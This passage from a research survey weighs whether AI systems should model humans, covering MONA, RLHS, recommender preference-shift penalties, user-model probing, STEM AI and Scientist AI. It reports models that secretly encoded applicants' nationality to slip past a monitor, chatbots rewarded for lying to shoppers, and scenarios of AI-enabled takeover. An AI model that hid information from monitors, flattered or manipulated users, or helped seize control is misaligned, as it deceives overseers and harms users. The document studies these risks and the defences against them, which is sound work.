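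The designer must draw the causal diagram, decide which parts of it are delicate, and observe those parts at least roughly, which is hard for beliefs. The designer must also estimate what people would have thought under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't supply that estimate, so it requires a simulation or further assumptions. The safeguard therefore includes its own human model. If that model's forecast is wrong, the planner may make worse decisions, but it still has no incentive to influence opinion, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on what the planner does.

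Removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental harm. In a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only for things that are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them, and they have no general way to prove stability. They give the example of a user whose current views make radicalising content the most interesting to recommend.

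This partly answers Garrabrant's worry, because overseers have less need to catch manipulative reasoning if manipulation isn't rewarded. But the designers themselves now have to decide which effects on people should count towards the reward, which is difficult.

### Penalising changes in what people want

If preferences can drift without any incentive, developers could measure the drift and penalise it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a human model to do this before a recommender reaches users. They train the model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers each user's preferences, predicts how a new recommender would change them, and acts as a simulated user for training that recommender.

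Nobody has a list of good and bad changes in preference, so the researchers compare each change with two that they somewhat trust. One is no change at all. The other, which they call natural, is the change that would have happened if the user had seen random recommendations. The recommender then maximises

$$\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here $\hat r(u)$ is how much the chosen items would engage someone with preferences $u$. The three terms use the user's current preferences, her original ones and her natural ones, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set their relative weights. A recommender that turns a cycling fan into a gossip fan and then shows her gossip scores well on the first term and probably badly on the other two.

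The researchers tested this only on simulated users. The table gives total scores over a sequence of recommendations, for recommenders trained with direct access to those users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

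The penalties reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30% and raised the sum of its three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. Since the researchers had trained it to maximise that sum, the rise shows that the penalties can work as designed, but not that users would be better off. The researchers had also made simulated users with certain preferences more predictable, so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement.

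In practice, developers would have to train against the learned human model, which contains errors. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model therefore ranked the two correctly but greatly overrated the more manipulative one. The unpenalised recommender may have learned to exploit the model's errors, but that can't be the whole reason. The model also overrated an unpenalised recommender that had never trained against it, estimating a total of 8.91 when the true total was 6.33.

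The method also assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices. When the researchers deliberately used a somewhat wrong rule, the inferred preferences were still fairly accurate, and worse predictions of users' choices were a good sign that the rule was wrong. But checking predictions would miss the errors that Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which a wrong account of someone's preferences predicts their choices perfectly.

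The penalty doesn't distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, so it leaves Garrabrant's question open. Someone who takes up chess because a recommender showed her a wonderful game has moved away from both baselines, just as she would have if the system had manipulated her. Carroll and his co-authors accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

### Rewarding one step at a time

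In the table, the recommender that maximised immediate engagement stayed closer to people's original preferences than the one that planned ahead. Short-sighted training does not reward a system for changing people now to get better results later. But many useful tasks require planning.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover some of that planning by having an overseer do it. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Rohin Shah, who had doubted that avoiding human models was worth the effort, was the senior author. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximises its reward now plus its expected rewards later:

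$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Big]$$

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval score:

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. Suppose the planner could write five careful, honest reports so that reviewers stop checking, then slip a bad design into the sixth. Ordinary training could reinforce the first five reports because the sixth leads to a high reward. Under MONA, the planner is trained on each report using only that report's own reward and approval, so the later reward gives it no reason to build trust.

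The researchers tested this with a language model that handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Then it accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the task so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model could therefore decide more accurately if it secretly encoded nationality in the rewrite.

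Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its summaries. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, it described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and an English teacher's as worryingly tight. It scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the same change had no effect on it. Both models received the same rewards for each step, but ordinary training let the reward for the decision reinforce the way the model had written the summary.

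The monitor had less effect than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hinted at nationality instead of mentioning it, probably because it had tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

MONA reduces performance, since a system trained this way will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues point to a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance. How much performance is lost depends on how good the overseer's forecasts are. If the overseer correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly optimised MONA system does at least as well as that expert.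 In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

Random errors by the overseer don't necessarily ruin the method. In a small grid world, noisier approval made the short-sighted agent less reliable at the task, but letting it look a few steps ahead restored its performance without bringing back the cheating. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the system can learn to exploit them within a single step. Under MONA, reward still depends on the overseer's opinion of an action, so a planner could still win approval with one misleading leaflet, and a chatbot could still win it with flattery.

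MONA therefore addresses Garrabrant's worry about long schemes, but not his worry about single actions. Overseers can remove the reward for a long scheme without recognising the manipulative reasoning behind it. MONA also relies on approval of each step, a kind of process-level feedback, which teaches the system about its overseers.

### Simulating consequences before asking for feedback

Flattery and false promises work when the judge rates advice immediately, because the judge has to guess what will happen next and the system can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduce reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which simulates what a user would do after getting advice and how it would turn out. The judge sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating.

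Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. In the paper's scoring, buying an unsuitable product is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. If a chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set has 8K and she is 95% sure the claim is true, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9. Honest advice leaves her with nothing to buy, which is worth 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. Feedback given after she sees the outcome favours honest advice, because the purchase turned out to be worth −1.

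A language model played the shoppers and judges during training. In a later study, 200 people asked the finished chatbots about products whose features they couldn't see and decided whether to buy one.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
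| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one was much more useful. This is fairly strong evidence for judging advice in hindsight when one fact, such as the resolution, largely determines whether the advice was good.

In tests with simulated shoppers, a less accurate simulator did only a little worse than a more accurate one. A small chatbot trained on immediate feedback led to decisions worth −0.71 on average. Hindsight simulated by a much larger model raised that to 0.18, and hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model raised it to 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to distort outcomes, because developers can withhold the conversation from the simulator, so its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

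That seems right about creating errors, but training could still reward a chatbot for steering people towards errors that already exist. If the simulator wrongly predicted that a cheap brand of television lasts twenty years, recommending that brand would earn good ratings. The researchers also prove that a judge who sees far enough ahead will choose almost as if she had seen everything, but the proof assumes she follows the Boltzmann rule. The result limits the harm from stopping a simulation too early, but not the harm from simulating the wrong thing. Simulating ten years of a transit network would also be much harder than checking a television's resolution.

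MONA and RLHS conflict over whether the judge should see consequences. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the hindsight in RLHS brings back multi-step cheating. In another version of the loan experiment, they based approval for each rewritten application on a separate, fixed model's decision after reading it. The system learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model picked up the hints. Even a prediction market could cause this problem. Traders who noticed the hints would forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

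The loan experiment shows that outcomes are a bad guide when they come from the same flawed reward that the system can exploit, and the shopping study shows that forecasts are too when the system controls what the judge knows. Hindsight looks better for advice in a single conversation with an outcome that people can check, while the case for MONA is stronger for a long task whose final score nobody fully trusts. Neither method requires anyone to separate acceptable from unacceptable reasoning, but hindsight can expose a lie only if the simulated outcome reveals it.

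### Reading and editing a chatbot's model of its user

Garrabrant worried about what overseers can see inside a system, so the most direct response is to inspect the human model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for a model of the user inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Then they trained probes to predict these traits from the chatbot's internal activity. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations they weren't trained on.

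A trait that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect the chatbot's answers, so the researchers also edited the internal activity. The edit replaces $x$ with $x+Nv$, where $x$ is the activity, $v$ is a direction associated with a trait, and $N$ sets the strength. For each trait, they asked 30 questions with the user model pushed in opposite directions, and had GPT-4 guess which answer went with which setting. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time. When the edits used directions from the probes that read the traits best, it was right 80% to 93% of the time.

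The edits revealed behaviour that reading alone wouldn't have. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then used a dashboard that showed the chatbot's current guesses about them and let them change those guesses. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were 78% accurate on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even a wrong guess could help explain the chatbot's answers. One man saw that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which was why it kept suggesting dresses. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the sample was small and highly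 educated and the researchers studied only one chatbot.

Overseers can edit a system's model of a user, keep the question the same, and see whether the advice gets worse. Garrabrant's argument doesn't cover this test. The test could have exposed the chatbot that encouraged only susceptible users in the study by Williams and colleagues, if someone had found a direction for susceptibility. Susceptibility would probably be harder to label than the four demographic traits that Chen and colleagues worked with.

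The test shows that information about a person changed an answer, but people still have to judge whether it should have. The man who got the dresses would have welcomed advice based on his actual gender. But a woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said the discovery made her sad.

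## Building useful systems without human models

A chatbot with no model of its user couldn't have mistaken a man for a woman and offered him dresses, but it would have been a much worse chatbot. Some valuable work doesn't involve talking to anyone, though, and a few researchers have asked how much AI could achieve if developers used it only for such work.

The simplest version is STEM AI, named after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes training a system purely on abstract technical problems and using transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, to confirm that it isn't considering anything else. The system might design a bridge for a new transit line from the loads and the properties of steel, while people decide where the line should go. Hubinger was interested mainly because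 such a system would be far less able to trick anyone than one with detailed models of human behaviour.

### Four tests for STEM AI

Hubinger put all 11 proposals through the same four tests. The first, outer alignment, is whether people would like a system that really pursued the objective its developers trained it on. He thought STEM AI would probably fail. The best possible solver of technical problems could use more computers and energy, would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, and would have nothing in its objective about leaving people alone. This failure might not matter in practice if training never produces a system that pursues the objective so single-mindedly, but much then depends on the second test.

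Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a system that is trying to do what the objective specifies. For STEM AI, the hope is that the system never thinks about anything beyond its technical problems. Hubinger points out that this isn't quite enough, because a system that thinks only about mathematics could still create another system that thinks about other things. For instance, if asked for a fast way to schedule trains, it might produce a learning program that then learned about the passengers.

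He saw two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the system from containing any process that searches for ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow such processes but make sure they are short-sighted, choosing outputs by a fixed standard and ignoring the consequences. He expected either to be easier without human models, because modelling an agent such as a person makes a system more likely to become an agent itself. Kumar and Garrabrant had rated that effect as slight, so it only weakly supports the second test.

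The other two tests concern competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method and stay ahead. For STEM AI, this depends on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with problems in areas like language. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger called this one of the biggest sticking points, since a system confined to technical problems can't do most jobs. But he thought solving problems like protein folding and nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other use of AI, and could help cure major illnesses.

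Hubinger worried most that STEM AI couldn't help align the next AI system. It is the only one of his 11 proposals with this limitation, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align AI with them. It could therefore leave the world worse off. If it designed much faster computer chips, powerful AI would become easier to build without anyone learning more about how to make it safe. He suggested pointing the system at technology that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), but he found it quite unclear whether that would work.

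His claim may be a little too strong, because some alignment research looks like pure mathematics. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, can be done without any facts about humans. But it still involves reasoning about agents, which Garrabrant and Shah would both have wanted to keep out of the system.

### How much other designs need to know about people

STEM AI is one of several designs intended to work with less information about people. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they need, starting with the least.

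| Design | What people supply | What the system could learn about people from it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, as in AlphaGo Zero | The rules of a game | That somebody found the game worth playing |
| Formal specification | A goal that a computer can check | What the authors thought to include |
| AlphaFold | Protein structures measured in laboratories | Which proteins interest biologists |
| Impact measure | A goal, and a penalty for changing too much | Whatever the goal requires |
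| Scientist AI | Data of every kind, including human writing | Potentially a great deal |

The approaches in the first two rows work only for tasks with an exact test. Garrabrant thought methods close to self-play might extend to mathematics and to physics inside a simulation. He could imagine turning the design of a quantum computer into mathematical questions, but he didn't know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

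An impact measure has no fixed place in the order, because it only restrains a system that gets its goal from elsewhere. A system that designs a bridge and one that plans the whole network could work under the same penalty, but the planner would still need to know about passengers.

### A scientist that studies people

The last row is a different sort of proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and has no goals in it. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal. One part of the system generates theories that would explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI could help human scientists, and it could act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another system's proposed action is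 to cause harm.

Scientist AI learns from human writing but is supposed to treat it as evidence to explain. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the non-profit that Bengio leads as scientific director, describes this as separating "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". Suppose the system gives a 10% chance that the new line will stop at the hospital, then reads a resident's post saying that it will. The system estimates that such a post has an 80% chance of appearing if there is a hospital stop and, because residents often misread the map, a 40% chance if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the post raises the probability of a hospital stop only to about 18%. If the system had instead assumed that residents almost never make this mistake, and lowered the 40% to 1%, the post would have raised the probability to about 90%.

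The system avoids the residents' error because it has a good model of how residents go wrong. Scientist AI therefore still relies on human models, but it doesn't imitate people or try to please them. Bengio and colleagues consider both dangerous, and they are much more worried about imitation than Cohen and Hutter are. No person has ever taken over the world, but an AI that imitates people could run thousands of copies of itself in parallel, which no person could do. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with such advantages and an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous.

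Bengio and colleagues' case depends on the claim that a scientist can model agents without being one. Hubinger raised a difficulty with this in 2020, while discussing a related proposal to train a predictor and study what it had learned instead of letting it act. A world model that can answer the question "What is the best action for this agent here?" probably has to search for good actions internally. Such a search may be harmless if it only produces an answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn their system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back what happened. They want guardrails, security and laws to prevent this.

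Predictions can also change what they predict, as when an election forecast affects who turns out to vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect.

In 2026, Bengio's team tried to put the safety argument on a mathematical footing in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Training can penalise the predictor for predicting badly, but never for what happens because somebody used the prediction. The paper calls the resulting property consequence-invariance. A predictor $Q$ has it when

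$$Q=\sigma Q\quad\text{for all }\sigma\in\mathcal{C}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of transformations called consequence shufflings. Roughly, the predictions must stay the same if we rearrange the consequences of using them. A transit forecaster with this property wouldn't predict empty trains to get a line cancelled. The property doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that gives the same answer to every question has it. It is also hard to test from outside, and the paper doesn't offer it as a practical test.

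According to LawZero, the main result is that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under clearly stated conditions. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonesty across many separate answers, which nothing in training encourages. This is an advance on the 2025 proposal, which was deliberately written without equations. But the result depends on its conditions, and nobody can yet check whether a finished system meets them. LawZero (2026) was still developing Scientist AI on 16 September, when it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for researchers and computing infrastructure.

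LawZero will probably need the money. At its launch, Bengio said that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that somebody would have to train it at the same scale as the leading systems, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Scientist AI can at least learn from the same human writing as its rivals, while STEM AI gives up most of that writing.

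### How information about people gets in

Training data without human writing still contains information about people. A system trained only on engineering drawings could use the staircases, door handles and keyboards in them to work out roughly how tall people are and what their hands are like. Textbook exercises usually get harder through a chapter, so their order shows what people find difficult. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano writes that some leakage seems inevitable, because human artefacts show how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them.

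Much of this is harmless. The audit argument is about information on the mistakes overseers make, and a system can learn very little about those from the height of a stair. Programming exercises are more worrying because, although they are thoroughly technical, many come with automatic tests written by people. A system trained on thousands of them could learn which errors test writers tend to forget to check for, and an auditor would want to keep that kind of information from it.

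Christiano thought moderate leakage might be fine but said it would make him quite uncomfortable. He objected more broadly that the approach resembles security through obscurity, in which a lock is safe only while nobody knows how it works. Developers would be relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from systems that keep getting better at working things out. If a system worked out how people's attention fails, nobody could change those facts the way a bank can change a stolen password.

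He prefers methods that would still work if the system had a good model of people and of its own training. He has sometimes hoped to make training too complicated for a system to predict by adding other machine-learning systems to it, so that the complexity of training can grow along with the system. He compares this to keeping a key secret, which cryptographers accept, rather than hiding how the lock works.

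Hiding information also doesn't rule out every way of getting a human simulator, a reporter that says what people would believe instead of what it knows. A system trained to answer people's questions can learn how people describe the world from the questions and answers themselves. Christiano grants that hiding information would break the specific arguments he had given for why honest answers might be hard to train. He said he might return to the idea if everything else failed, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

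### Testing for something the tester already knows

Developers who tried to keep knowledge of people out of a system would want to check that they had succeeded. A comment on Christiano's post describes the obvious method as a game in which a second network, the adversary, reads the system's internal activity and tries to extract a forbidden fact. Developers train the system until the adversary can't extract it.

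This works if the adversary doesn't already know the fact. The chance of guessing a random 20-bit number is about one in a million, so an adversary that gets it right almost certainly read it in the system. But if the question is whether people tend to skim long documents, an adversary that knows anything about people will answer yes, whatever the system contains.

Developers could use an adversary that starts with no information about people and give it too little time or computing power to learn. But the system might then hold the information in a form that such a weak adversary can't decode. Developers could also test for private facts about the particular people who oversee the system, which the adversary could get only from the system. But a system could lack all of those facts and still have a very good model of how people in general make mistakes.

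### Filtering one subject out of the training data

The best evidence on keeping knowledge out of a language model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning material related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, giving some models filtered text and others unfiltered text.

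The filter flagged documents that contained several terms from a technical list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

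O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a second version, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

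The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the forbidden subject. The models held up well through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand.

We may learn more about the problem of checking from a gentler test. The researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text that wasn't about the subject, so any improvement would suggest that the knowledge had been there all along. Models that had learned the subject and then had it suppressed soon recovered it, while the filtered models didn't improve. This is a way to tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge without teaching the system the answer. Using it to test for knowledge of people would require training text that doesn't teach the system about people, so formal proofs might work but an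 encyclopaedia wouldn't.

Filtering was much less effective when the models were given the missing information directly. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models then answered well. Suppressing the subject as well as filtering it prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. A system that is supposed to know nothing about people could get such information from the task itself, since a brief for a transit network, for example, describes the passengers.

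Even false text about a subject can teach a model something. O'Brien and colleagues expected that adding documents full of wrong biology would confuse their filtered models further, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

Filtering out text about people would be harder for two reasons, the first being the amount of text to remove. In a hypothetical collection of 100 million documents, 100,000 might deal with a dangerous branch of biology, while 90 million might contain something about how people think or behave.

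| Subject | Documents about it | Left after a filter that catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| People | 90 million | 900,000 |

The same filter shrinks the collection to about 11 million documents, and it leaves nine times as many documents about people as there were about biology before filtering.

The other reason is the kind of knowledge involved. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has worked much less well, and that in other researchers' experiments it sometimes made models easier to attack. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Some knowledge of people is precise, such as the results of a psychology experiment. But most of what a manipulator uses, such as knowing that flattered readers check less carefully, is spread thinly across novels,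 emails and reviews.

The study also has limits. Its models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The study shows that developers can remove one narrow subject with little downside. They would have to remove far more than 9% of the documents to remove information about people, and the study doesn't show what the downsides of that would be.

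### What the rivals learn from

The disadvantage of training without human data matters because competing systems don't share it. In July 2026, LawZero described the most powerful AI systems as learning first from human writing and then from users' approval. STEM AI would use neither. Its rivals are also strong in technical subjects. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI already beat the vast majority of people in mathematics and programming competitions. A developer who wants a strong mathematical system has an obvious reason to start from human writing, whatever else goes into the training.

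The need for human writing is less obvious in physics. Shah argued that a system has to get general reasoning from somewhere, and that copying it from people is much easier than discovering it through something like evolution. He accepted that AlphaFold had worked without copying human reasoning, but he would have bet against a system learning to reason well about science in general that way. Garrabrant thought developers could build in some of what they know about good decision-making, and he wasn't sure that learning from people's actual reasoning would add much. Shah disagreed, though not confidently.

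Developers have since done what Shah expected. That doesn't prove that the alternative is unworkable, since a company that isn't trying to avoid human models has no reason to exclude useful data. A fair comparison would require training two systems with the same amount of computing power, one only on technical material and the other on everything.

The result would depend heavily on what counts as technical. A physics paper records people's reasoning, including their hunches and their attempts to convince a referee. A system trained on millions of papers would learn much of how humans reason, and a good deal about physicists too. If developers allow only equations and measurements, the data contains less information about people, but the system has to discover more of the reasoning itself. Hubinger's phrase "abstract science, engineering, and/or mathematics problems" suggests the stricter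 reading, which is safer but probably less competitive.

### Too capable to stay ignorant, or too limited to matter

Shah thought that STEM AI might be the safer choice for a system somewhat more capable than people, because a system that doesn't know about people can't easily plan to betray them. But the further he imagined scaling it up, the more it frightened him. A system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. A very capable system could learn about them quickly and then act against them. Amplification would offer at least some hope that the system was really trying to help.

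The biology results are only loosely relevant here. Ten thousand steps of training didn't undo the effect of the filtering, so ignorance can be fairly durable in a small model. But a single passage was enough to get around the filtering, and a system that searches for information would find more than one.

His other objection was that a system limited enough to be safe might not change anything. Avoiding human models helps only if nobody builds the more useful kind of system before researchers have made it safe. In 2019, Shah saw two ways this could happen. The world could coordinate very strongly, or one developer could get far ahead and use its system to stop everyone else. In the second case, the system would have to help with a plan to take control of events while knowing nothing about how society would react. People would have to think of the plan themselves and use the system as a source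 of some particular technology. He found this especially hard to believe, though he admitted he was relying mostly on intuition. By 2021, he thought it might be possible but would still have bet against it. Considering the whole plan and not just the risks, he guessed that amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

A participant in the 2021 discussion added that taking control would be the easier part. Somebody with a powerful new technology might take control of the world and still have to solve the problem of making AI safe.

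Garrabrant replied that a system without human models would only have to be used for a while. He didn't want to rely on one forever, because human values have to get into the future at some point. The system would only need to produce something that made a safer approach possible. His example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent a way to scan brains. People could then run an enormous number of scanned humans who consult one another, which iterated amplification tries to approximate with trained systems. He thought using the scanned humans themselves would be much safer than using trained systems, and that only a lack of computing power and technology prevents it.

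This largely answers the first objection, because developers could stop before the system became capable enough to learn about people on its own. Shah said he was happy to postpone the problem. The second objection is harder to answer, because the plan requires a technology that is powerful enough to change the outcome and that a system can invent while it is still limited enough to stay ignorant of people. Garrabrant admitted that he had no good account of how this could happen under real physics. He could only describe an imaginary universe in which solving one mathematical puzzle unlocks unlimited computing power, which shows that the plan isn't impossible in principle.

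Brain scanning is also an awkward example for him, as whole-brain emulation is for Hubinger. To design a scanner that captures a person, a system has to learn which features of a brain make people think and act as they do, and this is the subject its developers had worked to keep from it.

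## How researchers weigh usefulness against risk

Anyone using AI to design a brain scanner would have to decide how much the system may learn about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* recommended modeling people very well or not at all, and choosing early. Shah treats the choice as a matter of degree, which allows for a system that models people a little.

### Very well or not at all

The rule is right only if a rough human model is worse than both an accurate one and no model at all. That depends on how quickly the benefits and harms grow as the model improves. The table gives made-up scores for two possibilities.

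| Human model | Benefit minus harm, if a rough model helps little | Benefit minus harm, if a rough model helps a lot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Rough | 2 − 3 = −1 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Accurate | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

Designers should avoid a rough model of humans if it provides a fifth of the benefit of an accurate one but does half the harm. A rough model is the best choice if most of the benefit comes from the first gains in accuracy and most of the harm comes from later ones.

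The rule fits the harm from misreading people's preferences fairly well. A system with no human model doesn't guess at preferences, a rough model guesses badly, and an accurate one usually guesses better. The rule doesn't fit as well for the two worries that Kumar and Garrabrant emphasised, which are manipulation and audits losing their independence. Street expects a language model to pose a greater risk of deceiving or out-negotiating its users as it reads them more accurately, and audits become less independent as a system learns more about its auditors.

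Better human models aren't always more useful. Critch and Krueger describe experiments from 2019 in which Milli and Dragan compared robots that took people's actions literally with robots that interpreted them as teaching. The literal robots did better, even when people were trying to teach.

Shah's scale from 0 to 10 allows for such cases. Garrabrant joked that it gave them one dimension where they had had none. One dimension may still be too few, since a transit planner could score 8 for its knowledge of passengers and 1 for its knowledge of the city's reviewers.

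The advice to choose early is better supported, at least for training data. The biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that leaving a subject out of training is more robust than suppressing it afterwards. But developers can decide later which uses of a system's knowledge to reward, as they do in MONA.

### What Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about

Garrabrant and Shah thought that a plan without human models would probably fail. In 2021, Garrabrant gave a moderate probability to the claim that very capable systems are much easier to align if they don't model people. He gave a small but non-negligible probability to the claim that such systems could get the world through the dangerous period. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about both claims.

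Shah and Garrabrant differed far more about the alternative. Shah thought amplification was likely to work. He also thought researchers should choose a plan that would probably work and could halve the risk over one that probably wouldn't work. Garrabrant said he had no plan he thought was likely to work, so an unlikely one looked better to him.

Part of this difference came from how much they trusted oversight. Garrabrant had no hope that people could tell a system that was manipulating its overseers from one that was carrying out amplification as intended. Shah expected oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation. Garrabrant suggested that this disagreement might explain more than any general difference in optimism about AI does.

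Shah also had some hope about how systems generalise to cases their training didn't cover. He thought a system might usually learn the behaviour its developers intended, though he warned of many caveats. If he is right, the question-answering system in the diamond vault would usually learn to report what it knows, and the overseers would less often have to detect a human simulator.

This reflected a broader optimism. In an August 2019 interview, Shah gave an extremely rough estimate of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from people focused on the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually enough for researchers to notice and correct problems. Someone who expects this will want to improve the way AI is already being developed.

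Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about what that path was. Garrabrant said that if nobody had ever thought about AI safety, AI would have stayed closer to plain problem-solving, with less analysis of humans. Shah replied that developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward function. Garrabrant agreed that Shah was probably right.

Shah also considered competitiveness. He accepted that few people worked on avoiding human models, but he thought this was because the work would matter only in the narrow set of futures where developers could hold back despite competition. He suggested that anyone who wanted to avoid human models should first work out how to reach one of those futures. If a single developer got far enough ahead to stop everyone else, it could take its time over safety after taking control, so research done now would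 have to help before then. Any safety measures would also have to leave the system capable enough to help the developer take control.

Participants in the 2021 discussion also disagreed about whether science alone could give one developer that much power. One imagined being the first to invent nuclear weapons, in 1800, and thought advanced technology could bring a decisive advantage in many ways. Shah found this hard to believe unless the inventor was already a major power. Another participant could not see how to take over the world with such a weapon, even if enormous destruction were acceptable.

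### Putting numbers on the choice

Shah complained in 2019 that essays like Kumar and Garrabrant's pointed vaguely at ways things could go wrong, when they should make a full case for the expected impact of the work. A crude version of that case needs two probabilities for each approach: the chance that developers can build a useful enough system soon enough, and the chance that such a system would be safe.

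$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{workable})\times P(\text{safe}\mid\text{workable})$$

Suppose the route with human models is 90% likely to be workable and, if workable, 60% likely to be safe. Its chance of success is $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. The route without human models might be only 5% likely to be workable but, if workable, 90% likely to be safe, which gives $0.05\times0.9=0.045$. The first route is 12 times as likely to succeed, even though it is much less safe.

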